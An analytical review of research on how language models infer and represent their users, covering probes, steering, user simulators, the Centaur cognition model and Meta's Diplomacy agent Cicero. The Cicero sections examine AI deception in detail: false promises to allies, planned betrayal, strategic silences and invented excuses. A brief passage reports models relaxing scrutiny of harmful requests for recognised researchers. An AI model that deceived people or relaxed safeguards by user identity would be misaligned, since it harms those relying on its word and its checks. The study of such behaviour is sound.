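Removing a signal that the model produces on its own is a better test, because it shows whether the model normally depends on that signal. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared matched conversations with and without a demographic cue in five models. They found a signal in the activations whose strength tracked the change in the model's recommendations, with correlations up to 0.87. Removing this signal could suppress the cue's influence, often more effectively than a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics. Whether they could remove one trait's influence without affecting the others depended heavily on the model and the trait.

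This is good evidence that models use cues about their users. But the researchers chose the cues, and people seldom give such clear ones when they ask for help with something like a spreadsheet.

### Real conversations

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the test that Garg asks for. It uses about 34,500 conversations between chatbots and real people who had reported their own traits but had not been asked to display them in their messages.

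The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B and scored them by macro F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights small and large groups equally. The probes beat guessing in some of the later layers, but the best scores were only about 40 out of 100 with all groups included and about 70 when the probe chose between two equally common groups. Asking a model directly worked no better. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, did better than always naming the most common group for only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency.

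The researchers also added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the ends of the conversations. The recommended salary differed by up to $20,000 between conversations, but where demographic groups differed significantly, the largest gap between two groups averaged only $342. The topic of a conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics. A person who had been discussing travel might get a different figure from one who had been discussing a job search, even if the model had inferred nothing about their age or gender.

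These results suggest that the near-perfect scores of 2024 were due in large part to the role-playing. They don't rule out that models form a picture of the user, because a probe trained on people's true traits is also marked wrong when it correctly reads the model's mistaken guess, as it would have been for the man who kept getting dresses.

### Training on the model's own guesses

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training on the model's beliefs about users instead of users' true traits. "Beliefs" here means the probabilities the model gives when asked about the user. The method has four steps.

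1. The researchers show the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user. The questions cover 13 traits, including gender, income and trust in AI. The researchers vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the results to get a probability for each answer.
2. They run the conversation through the model without the questions and take the activations at the last token in one layer. A "read map" compresses these 4,096 numbers into 128.
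3. They give a second copy of the model a question about the user but not the conversation. A "write map" converts the 128 numbers into a change in this copy's activations.
4. They train the two maps, and nothing else, to make the second copy's answers match the probabilities from the first step.

The second copy can learn about this user only through the 128 numbers, so they must contain whatever it needs to reproduce the answers. The researchers used about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts. They included the adversarial prompts because ordinary chats contain few hostile users.

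To change the model's representation of the user from male to female, the method averages the 128 numbers over conversations where the model represented the user as female, subtracts the average for male, and adds the difference through the write map. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits flipped 78% of the model's answers about the user, compared with 21% for the same procedure on the full activations and 13% for a random vector. The method also beat steering on the full activations in OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B, by 23 and 13 percentage points respectively.

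The comparison favours the new method because the researchers had trained the write map to change answers to the same questions. For ordinary replies, they give examples in which the steered model changed a story's protagonist or recommended a different film. They also found that the intent a model attributes to its user affects whether it refuses a request.

The interventions were not very selective. Changing one trait also flipped 37% of the answers about the other twelve. Some spillover is reasonable, since a model that revises its estimate of someone's income should probably also revise its estimate of their education. But a researcher who steers one trait and sees a reply change cannot be sure that trait caused the change.

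Holmov and colleagues also tested the older approach of putting a cue about the user into the prompt and training a probe to detect it. They modelled their version on *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), which used short introductions by imaginary users. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's macro F1 was 0.99 on explicit cues but 0.43 on natural conversations, where it had to predict the model's own guess. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.67 there using the 128 numbers and 0.70 using the full activations. The improvement came from the natural training data, since compression slightly lowered the score.

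It remains unclear what the 128 numbers represent. They come from activations computed before the model saw any question about the user, so the model had the information for its guess by then but may not yet have made the guess. When models answer questions about characters, they seem to retrieve what they need when they reach the question, and they might also work out a user's probable income from the topic and tone only when someone asks. The researchers compared their reading scores with those from full activations and random vectors, but not with those from a classifier that sees only the text, so Garg's objection still applies to that part of their evidence.

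### Unequal replies without a picture of the user

A model could treat groups of users differently without representing the groups. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" in place of "I", and adjectives like "lovely". The other removed them.

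Across four models, requests with women-associated wording tended to get plainer and less formal replies, most clearly for emails and job applications. Simple imitation of the request does not fully explain this. On most measures, the complexity of the request explained little of the variation in the reply, and replies were no more polite even though those requests contained far more polite phrases.

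The researchers then told the model to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. The names had almost no effect on the replies, while the wording had about the same effect as before. A linear probe on Llama-3.2-3B distinguished the two kinds of wording with 98.8% accuracy, but identified the gender of the name only 71.7% of the time.

We can't learn much about a user model from either figure. The first has the problem Garg describes, since GPT-4 inserted the features and a simple text search could find them. The second is lower than the text allows, because the name appears in the prompt and a classifier using word counts would be almost perfect once it had learned the twenty names. The probe used the average of each layer's activations, in which a single name has little weight.

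Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use wording as a proxy for gender. The result for names makes this doubtful, because if replies became plainer when the model took the user for a woman, a woman's name should have had some effect too. Perhaps the models have instead learned that requests in a relaxed style tend to receive relaxed answers. The consequences for the user would be the same, but removing the model's representation of gender might not fix the problem.

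### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

Demographic traits are a limited test of a user model, since what a person wants from a conversation usually matters more to the reply than their age. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studies messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. In one version, the person has just said they are proud of it and rarely share their work. In the other, they have asked for blunt criticism. Both versions end identically, and the probe reads the model's activations just before it replies.

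Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each intent, trained the probe on seven, and tested it on the eighth. Word counts were useless on the unseen phrasing, with an accuracy of 0.48, while the probe reached 1.00 in all six models. By Garg's formula, the probe recovered all of the headroom.

A model might manage this by understanding a stated wish, without inferring anything about the person. Kwon therefore tested messages that only hinted at the intent, for example by mentioning that the birdhouse was a birthday present for the sender's mother or was going into a portfolio. Accuracy was 0.87 to 0.95, against 0.65 for word counts, which closes 63% to 86% of the gap between word counts and perfect accuracy. This is better evidence of inference than any of the demographic probes provide, although the messages followed templates and concerned only one kind of aim.

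The models did not always act on the intent. When the person had said they were proud, three of the six models withheld unrequested feedback only 57% to 65% of the time. Steering raised this to between 85% and 98%. The other three already withheld it 82% to 93% of the time. Kwon tried 48 random directions of the same size in two of the models, and none had as large an effect as the learned direction.

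However, the same steering also suppressed criticism that people had asked for. With steering, one model gave feedback on 7% of such requests, down from 77%. The direction can make a model behave as though the person wanted praise without making it more responsive to what they want.

The gap between representing and acting resembles one Ackerman found, where models could state a character's false belief but often failed to act on it. In both cases, testing only behaviour would underestimate what the model had inferred.

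### What base models already contain

Most of this evidence comes from finished chatbots. Chen and colleagues studied only Llama-2-Chat, and Holmov and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models. These models might have learned to represent users from imitating human text or from later training that rewards helpful replies, and we cannot tell which by probing the finished model.

A base model, which has no user in the ordinary sense, processes a chat transcript as a document with two authors, one of whom is the person asking for help. The argument that a model predicts text better by making inferences about its author therefore applies to that person too. Chat training could turn an existing representation of an author into one of a user.

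Kwon's results support this for intent. In the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was 99% accurate on unseen phrasings, almost the same as in the instruction-tuned versions, so pretraining had already produced the representation, at least for this contrast. These studies include no comparable result for the demographic traits.

Later training may do more to change how a model uses such information. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base and final versions of six model families, using probes for a text's authorship and several baselines computed from the text itself. According to the paper, later training changed how the models read out what they represent. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) had models predict the judgments of different groups of people. A demographic profile improved the predictions of 10 out of 11 base models, but only 5 out of 12 instruction-tuned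 ones. The profile describes someone to imitate rather than the user, so this evidence concerns a different role. Still, it suggests that training a model as an assistant can make it worse at using a description of a person to predict that person.

Similarity between models is weaker evidence about where their user models come from. Holmov and colleagues found that their three models represented users in partly similar ways. When they rotated one model's user vectors to fit another's and inserted them into the second model, its belief changed to match the first's in 53% to 54% of the cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation. Either similar pretraining text or similar chat training could explain this.

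The same uncertainty applies to how models respond to particular people. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher. Models can recognise some authors by style alone, an ability that would help any predictor of text, but their reaction to a recognised researcher might have a different origin.

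In one case, researchers did trace an inference about users to later training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the user mentioned vodka, the only plausible clue.

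These descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers looked for independent evidence and found it in the fine-tuning data. Someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. To predict such a reply, a model has to infer the writer's native language from traces left in the English. Fine-tuning had therefore trained the model to look for a hidden fact about its users, but it was still a form of imitation because it rewarded the model for reproducing recorded replies.

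## Simulated users: copying replies or modeling the people who wrote them

A user simulator is a model that writes what a particular person, or people in general, would write, such as a comment on a news video or the next message to a chatbot. Developers use simulators to test and train assistants, and to preview how readers might react to an article or a policy. Many simulators are behavioural cloners, trained to copy real replies, so they offer a fairly direct test of whether copying what people say leads a model to represent why they say it.

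### Why a copied reply can miss the point

In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that copying replies mostly teaches a model surface habits. The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a language model to predict each token of a person's real reply, given the original post and a profile of the person. In the paper's example, someone who often uses emojis comments on a wildfire. The fine-tuned model reproduces the emojis but misses the person's main points, which include sympathy for the victims and disagreement with a policy.

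The training loss gives some reason to expect this. Suppose a person is equally likely to support or oppose a policy. Knowing their side in advance can reduce the total loss on their comment by at most 1 bit on average, however long the comment is, because the side carries only 1 bit of information. Learning the casual style of online comments might reduce the loss by that much every few words. Training rewards a model for predicting the person's opinion, but it may reward matching the style far more.

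Wu and colleagues therefore changed the reward. Their simulator, HumanLM, learns to describe six aspects of a person's state in words: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and communication. A belief is a general assumption, such as "loyalty has to be earned". A stance is agreement or disagreement with something specific. Communication covers how the person structures a message, such as whether they give evidence or just state a conclusion.

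During training, HumanLM receives a post and a profile, and writes several guesses at one of these states. A second language model, GPT-5 mini, compares the guesses with the person's real reply and scores each from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring guesses more likely. In other training examples, HumanLM reasons in writing and produces a full reply, which GPT-5 mini scores by how well it matches the main points of the real one. Scoring states separately shows which ones the model got right. If only the full reply were scored, one with the right stance and the wrong emotion might earn the same score as one with the wrong stance and the right emotion.

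### What HumanLM's scores show

The researchers tested HumanLM on a benchmark of 216,000 responses from 26,000 users, including YouTube comments, Amazon book reviews, Reddit opinions on personal disputes, comments on political blogs, messages to chatbots and emails from the company Enron. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out one to three key points in each real reply, scored how well the simulated reply covered them, and subtracted a penalty for irrelevant or contradictory material. A perfect score is 100. All the models in the table started from Qwen3-8b, an 8-billion-parameter model.

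| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on real replies | 6.5 |
| Fine-tuning on real replies with synthetic reasoning | 8.6 |
| No further training | 9.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on replies | 10.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on replies, with written reasoning | 10.4 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 |

HumanLM scored about twice as high as fine-tuning. The paper's headline improvement, an average of 16.3%, is smaller because it compares HumanLM with the best alternative on each dataset, and fine-tuning was never the best alternative. The improvements ranged from 4% on chatbot messages to 36% on book reviews.

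The best evidence that explicit states help is the rise from 10.4 to 13.2, since both models reasoned in writing and learned from scores for their replies. The larger rise from 6.5 to 10.3 came from rewarding replies for their main points instead of their exact words, and it required no explicit states.

That change also made training more like the test, because the researchers trained the reinforcement-learning models on much the same kind of score they later used to compare the models, though with a different model as judge. An imitator can lose points on such a score for having accurate probabilities. If 60% of similar people would support a policy, an imitator that samples at that frequency will match the real person's position 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always picks the more likely position will match it 60% of the time. Wu and colleagues sampled at a fairly low temperature,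 which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

Their fine-tuned model also seems to have imitated people poorly. They report that its replies were often too long and frequently expressed the opposite opinion to the real person's. Real comments in the news data averaged only 35 tokens, and a model that had learned people's surface habits should at least have matched that length. The fine-tuned model's low score is therefore weak evidence about what a model can learn by imitating people well.

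Even 13.2 out of 100 is low. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a person might write something different on another day. Without knowing how well people would match their own earlier replies, we can't tell how much the models could still improve. Using a language model as judge adds uncertainty, although Gemini 3 Pro ranked the models in the same order on the political comments.

Wu and colleagues also had 111 participants answer questions about themselves, write a reply to a Reddit post, and compare it with three simulated replies. Of these participants, 62 (55.9%) rated HumanLM's reply "mostly similar" or "nearly identical" to their own, against 50 (45.0%) for the best alternative. (Elsewhere the paper gives 68.6% for HumanLM, which no whole number of participants out of 111 would produce.) HumanLM's similarity ratings were significantly higher than those of both alternatives,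 but neither alternative was a fine-tuned imitator, so the study did not test the central contrast between state training and copying.

It is also unclear whether the states accurately describe the people. Suppose a tenant writes a furious comment about a housing policy because her landlord has just raised the rent. "Strong anger at the policy" would fit her comment but leave out why she was angry. The training rewards a description for agreeing with the reply, so a good summary of what someone wrote can score as high as an explanation of why they wrote it.

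The participants had described their own beliefs, emotions and other states before they saw the simulated replies. Comparing those descriptions with HumanLM's would have been a much better test, but the paper doesn't report doing that, or editing a state to see whether the reply changed. Its evidence that the states shape the replies consists of worked examples and correlations. For the Reddit posts, the strongest correlations involved goals and stances.

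### Giving simulators a hidden opinion

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues tested a different kind of hidden state, using logs of about 130,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. For each user message after the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an account of what the user supposedly thought of the chatbot's last answer. Each account included a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a few words of feedback, and judgments of whether the answer had followed instructions and whether the user reacted with criticism or praise.

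The researchers then trained Gemma 3 base models of three sizes to write this account and then the user's message. They trained other copies to write only the message. Both versions received a short description of what the user wanted from the conversation.

They used perplexity to measure how well each simulator predicted real messages. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits per token, so lower is better. They also checked whether each simulator criticised the chatbot at the same points as the real user.

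| Model | Perplexity, messages only | Perplexity, with hidden states | Criticism score (F1), messages only | Criticism score (F1), with hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 4.05 | 3.65 | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| 12 billion parameters | 3.33 | 3.13 | 74.4 | 73.0 |
| 27 billion parameters | 3.30 | 3.11 | 73.8 | 69.9 |

Hidden states improved the prediction of users' words at every model size, by about 0.09 bits per token for the middle model. But simulators trained only on messages were slightly better at criticising when real users did, mainly because simulators with hidden states missed more of the occasions when users criticised.

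The two measures also favoured different states, so the most useful description of the user depends on what the simulator has to predict. When the researchers trained the middle model to write only a rating before the message, its criticism score rose to 76.4, the best of any version, but its perplexity worsened to 3.63. Writing only a private thought gave a lower criticism score, 71.2, but a better perplexity, 3.29.

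These results support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that explicit states can help, but count against their idea that imitation hardly captures people's reactions. Plain imitators beat instruction-tuned models of the same size that were only told to act like users, whereas Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning made their model worse on average. One possible reason is that Naous and colleagues began with base models, while Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a finished chatbot. The kind of text may also matter. On chatbot messages, Wu and colleagues' fine-tuned model matched users' states better than the untrained one (9.9 versus 7.6). HumanLM scored 10.8 on those messages, and reinforcement learning without explicit states scored 11.4.

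The perplexity gains also don't show that the hidden states describe what users thought. By imitating accounts from Gemini, a much larger model, the simulators could pick up some of its knowledge about conversations. Writing an account also gives a simulator more computation before it produces the message. Either could improve predictions even if the accounts were fictional.

Naous and colleagues compared one part of the state with what people reported. They applied their simulators to 909 conversations whose users had rated the assistant. The simulators' ratings correlated with the users' ratings at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models. This is better evidence than HumanLM offers that a state corresponds to something in the person, although a rating also depends on the quality of the assistant's answers.

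### Centaur and the imitation of choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model to imitate participants in psychology experiments, where researchers often have competing theories of how people choose. They transcribed 160 experiments into text, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. In a typical task, a participant learns by trial and error which of two slot machines pays better. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the transcripts, computing the loss only on participants' responses, and called the model Centaur.

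They compared it with the original Llama and models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The figures below are average losses, in natural logarithms instead of bits.

| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama | Task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story around a familiar task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
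| The domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur's loss on new participants is equivalent to giving each choice they made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the task-specific models. It beat those models in all but one experiment. It also did well when a task's story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, when a third slot machine was added to a task that had two in the training data, and in six further kinds of experiment that were absent from its training.

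Part of Centaur's lead may come from adjusting its predictions to each participant's habits, since its input includes all the choices that person has made so far. Binz and colleagues fitted each task-specific model with one set of parameters for everyone, although psychologists usually fit such models to individuals. As in the game of novices and experts, past behaviour helps predict the next action without revealing the reasons for it.

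### Predicting choices without the task

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu traced much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices. For example, some people tend to repeat their last choice, and others tend to alternate. Centaur could beat the task-specific models even when the researchers removed the task. But on other tasks, it did worse than those models when the researchers removed the history of choices.

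Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks where it had done especially well. Centaur still beat the task-specific models on all four when the researchers removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". It beat them on two of the tasks when the input contained only earlier choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the task.

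The false instruction is weaker evidence than it seems. In the transcript that followed, the participant did not always answer "J", so a good model should have predicted that they would keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur also did better with the original instructions in every comparison, so it was using them to some extent. The results from choices alone are harder to dismiss, since a model that can predict people without knowing the task has little need to represent how they are solving it.

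Such errors become more visible when a model has to behave like a participant for a whole session. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why with a model that repeats the last choice. Suppose a person picks the left slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the right one 45 times. If the model sees the person's previous choice each time, it predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly and misses only the switch, but if it had to continue from its own choices, it would pick the left machine forever.

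When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play a game like this, it adapted only weakly after the better machine changed, and in some runs it never switched. Llama predicted choices less accurately but adapted more realistically. The reference players in this game were simulated, so the comparison with people is indirect. The researchers used human data for a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training. On that test, Centaur made many more errors than people did, and a task-specific model did better.

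The evidence from a third task is mixed. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's rate of good choices did not reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had run the same kind of simulation and reported that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored similarly. But they measured exploration differently, by fitting a parameter to Centaur's choices.

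In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues object more broadly that Centaur lacks basic constraints of human cognition, and that successful prediction isn't explanation. They found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a *Science* news story republished by Kritik Bakis. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly describes Centaur as a model of behaviour, because it proposes no mechanism of thought. Binz and colleagues had themselves said that the next step was to turn Centaur into a theory of cognition. In one experiment, they used its predictions to find cases that a simple decision rule had missed, and revised the rule until it fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

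In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), several of Centaur's creators and one of its critics acknowledge that Centaur diverges from people but argue that it can still help discover theories about them. Over 25 rounds, AI agents proposed theories of how people choose between two products, designed experiments to compare the theories, and ran them on Centaur. The researchers then tested the two surviving theories in ten experiments with real people. The better one predicted the share of people who chose each product with a typical error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 for the better of the two simple rules the agents had started from.

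This is good evidence against the claim that an imitator can teach us nothing about how people think, since theories that described only Centaur's quirks would not have predicted people so well. It doesn't show that Centaur makes decisions as people do. Jagadish and colleagues also chose favourable conditions. The task resembled one in Centaur's training data, and each choice was independent of the last, so the shortcuts critics had found could not have distorted the results much.

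### What better prediction leaves unrewarded

HumanLM and Centaur were each trained to do well on a particular score. Such training rewards modeling a person only as far as it improves the measured prediction, so a model need not get the person's reasons right when a summary or a habit predicts just as well. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) shows what this can leave out, using simulated pedestrians whose beliefs and preferences the researchers knew. Each pedestrian walked to one of 24 places and sometimes wrongly believed that a place was closed.

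The researchers trained two networks to estimate pedestrians' beliefs and preferences and to predict where they were going. The first had to base its predictions on those estimates and the path so far, while the second could bypass the estimates. Both predicted destinations about equally well, but only the first let the researchers change a pedestrian's estimated belief and get a new prediction directly. When they changed the estimate so that the pedestrian believed a place was closed, the predicted chance of going there fell.

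Doering and colleagues could check the estimates because they had created the pedestrians. They point out that data on real people don't record mental states, and that without such a record, nobody can distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has only learned something correlated with them.

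## Cicero: imitating Diplomacy players and planning against them

Most of the imitators described so far only predict people. Cicero, an AI system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, also used its predictions to choose its own moves. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains how it worked. AI systems have changed a great deal since then, but Cicero is still a useful example because imitation and planning were separate parts of it.

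In Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centers on a map. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. A player can order a unit to support another player's unit, so players need allies to advance. But no promise is binding, and a player can gain a lot by betraying an ally.

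### Predicting the other players

Cicero's designers had records of 125,261 online games, 40,408 of which included the players' conversations. They used behavioural cloning to train a model that predicts each player's moves from the board, recent moves and messages.

Cloning alone was brittle because a model can learn misleading correlations between what people say and what they do. For example, people mostly agree to proposals that suit them, then follow through. A cloned model could learn that agreement predicts the move, and expect a player who agreed to a ruinous proposal to carry it out. Copying people's moves also gave Cicero no direct way to play better than they did.

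Leaving out human data did not work either. In earlier research, a system that learned only by playing against itself was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people because it had not learned what human allies expect.

Cicero's planner, called piKL, combined the two approaches. It assumes that each player wants to do well but also tends to play as the cloned model predicts. The probability of a move a is then

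π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability the cloned model assigns to the move, and Q(a) is the move's expected value. λ controls how closely the prediction follows the cloned model. Because the value of a move depends on what the other players do, the planner recalculates everyone's probabilities many times.

Suppose France has a truce with England. The cloned model gives France a 90% chance of keeping the truce and a 10% chance of attacking. France's expected share of the final score is 0.30 if it keeps the truce and 0.40 if it attacks. With λ = 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of an attack by e^(0.10/0.1), or about 2.7, which raises the probability of an attack from 10% to 23%.

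| λ | Keep the truce | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 6% | 94% |

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports that, at some values of λ, planning of this kind had matched or beaten cloning at predicting human moves while also playing much better. Assuming that people want to win apparently helps to predict their moves, perhaps mainly those of stronger players. But Cicero's designers built this aim into its predictions for every player, so Cicero did not have to discover it from anyone's behaviour.

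Cicero's designers also accounted for what each player didn't know. If Cicero was planning with Germany to attack England, its prediction of England's moves used its conversation with England, not the one with Germany. The problem resembles a false-belief task, but the designers built in the separation between what different players know, which language models have to learn from text.

Cicero chose its own move by maximising Q(a) + λ ln τ(a), with λ set to only 0.003. Since τ takes the conversation into account, the second term favours moves that fit what Cicero has said, but only weakly. In the example, the attack loses 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.007, on this term relative to the truce, and gains 0.10 in Q. Even if France had promised peace so firmly that the cloned model gave an attack 1/1,000 the probability of the truce, the penalty would be only 0.021.

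### Choosing what to say

Cicero's messages came from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained further on the players' conversations. It predicted each message from the conversation so far, the board, the writer's rating, and the moves the writer intended for both sides. The records did not include these intentions, so the researchers trained another model to infer them, using only situations in which a lie detector classified the player as not lying about their orders.

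During play, the planner supplied the intended moves instead. Experts judged 93% of the resulting messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% when the language model was given the board but not the intended moves.

For the current turn, Cicero based its messages on the move it planned to make. This made Cicero more honest and better at coordinating, but could also reveal an attack to the victim. The designers therefore added a filter. The planner predicted how everyone would play after each candidate message, and the filter blocked messages that made Cicero's intended move less valuable.

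The filter used a model of people to select messages by their likely effects. It predicted what recipients would do but did not explicitly represent what they would believe. Cicero also reasoned about dialogue only in terms of moves in the current turn, so it did not calculate how a message would affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

### Results against people

From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with five-minute negotiations. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Seven equally good players would average about 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Nobody had told the other players that an AI was in their particular game, and nothing they wrote during play suggested that they had noticed.

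These scores do not measure how much Cicero gained by talking. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* by having copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games, with only three of the seven copies able to send messages. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centers, too little to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. This suggests that Cicero's strength was mostly strategic, though the test could understate the value of talking to humans because copies of one system may need to talk less than people do.

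### The dispute over its honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that the planner's control over the dialogue had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *AI Deception* after examining transcripts of Cicero's games. They call a system deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth, whether or not it has beliefs and goals of its own.

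In Park and colleagues' main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that the deception was premeditated, because Cicero planned the betrayal before it made the promise. They also describe other agreements that Cicero broke, including one with England for a demilitarised zone. These are weaker evidence of deception, because Cicero recalculated its plans whenever it sent or received a message, so an agreement could have matched its plan at the time.

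The North Sea messages show that Cicero misled England, but they don't show that the planner designed the trick, because the transcripts omit the moves Cicero intended when it wrote the messages. Cicero's promises about later turns came from a model that imitated people, so such a promise could be false without the planner having evaluated it. Some false promises were probably errors, since a filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65% of them in a test.

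Another of Park and colleagues' examples looks like pure imitation. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This excuse played no part in the planning, which dealt only with moves, but a model trained on human chat could easily produce it.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes a subtler pattern in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero was about to do something a player would dislike, the language model wrote candidate messages admitting it, and the filter rejected them all, so Cicero went silent. On the next turn, it quite often apologised for not seeing the player's message in time and said it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes it copied this from people, who often say such things after a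 silence. Players often accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, as long as Cicero did not use it repeatedly on the same person.

The silences came from two rules that each seem reasonable. One tied Cicero's messages to its real plans, and the other blocked messages likely to backfire. Together they let Cicero tell the truth when that helped it and otherwise say nothing. The apology was worse because it was a false statement that repaired the relationship after the damage. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it caused other players to accept, while acknowledging that Cicero's designers aimed for honesty.

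### Cicero compared with human players

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often Cicero broke commitments and persuaded people. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero, and Cicero won 20 of them. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these people knew they faced an AI. Before each round of negotiation, the players recorded the moves they planned to make, and they marked any message they sent or received that they considered a lie.

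A program then compared the messages with the moves. It counted a commitment as broken if a player agreed to a move and did not make it. It counted persuasion as successful if a player made a suggested move that had not been in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
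| Cicero to human | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

By these measures, people were less reliable but more persuasive than Cicero. Yet they suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They were poor at detecting lies, recognising only 5 of the 45 that people admitted telling each other. They also lied more often to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of those to humans.

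The figures for broken commitments are rough. In a check on a sample of messages, only about half the messages the program flagged were broken commitments, and it missed 29% of the real ones. The comparison between people and Cicero is therefore only reliable if the program makes similar errors for both. The program judged persuasion more accurately, and 81% of the cases it flagged were correct. But players could have distrusted Cicero because they knew it was an AI, which could explain part of its low success rate.

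These results are compatible with Park and colleagues' examples, because Cicero could keep its word about specific moves more often than people did and still deceive them. The program checked only whether players made the specific moves they had agreed to. It could not detect false offers of alliance, convenient silences or invented excuses, which made up much of Cicero's deception.

### What imitation and planning each contributed

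Cicero used imitation as the starting point for predicting how people would respond to the board and to each other's messages. A prediction that England will leave its coast undefended could be used to attack England or to help it. The planner gave Cicero a reason to exploit the prediction, because it rated moves by how much they improved Cicero's position. Other goals that depend on people's responses, such as winning users' approval, could give a system a similar reason.

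Imitation alone could also have led to deception, because people lie in Diplomacy and a model that faithfully copied all their messages would copy the lies too. Cicero's designers tried to tie its messages to its real plans, which may have made it more honest than a pure imitator, at least about its next move. Neither Park and colleagues nor Wongkamjan and colleagues compared Cicero with such an imitator, so their evidence cannot show whether planning increased deception overall or mainly changed its form.

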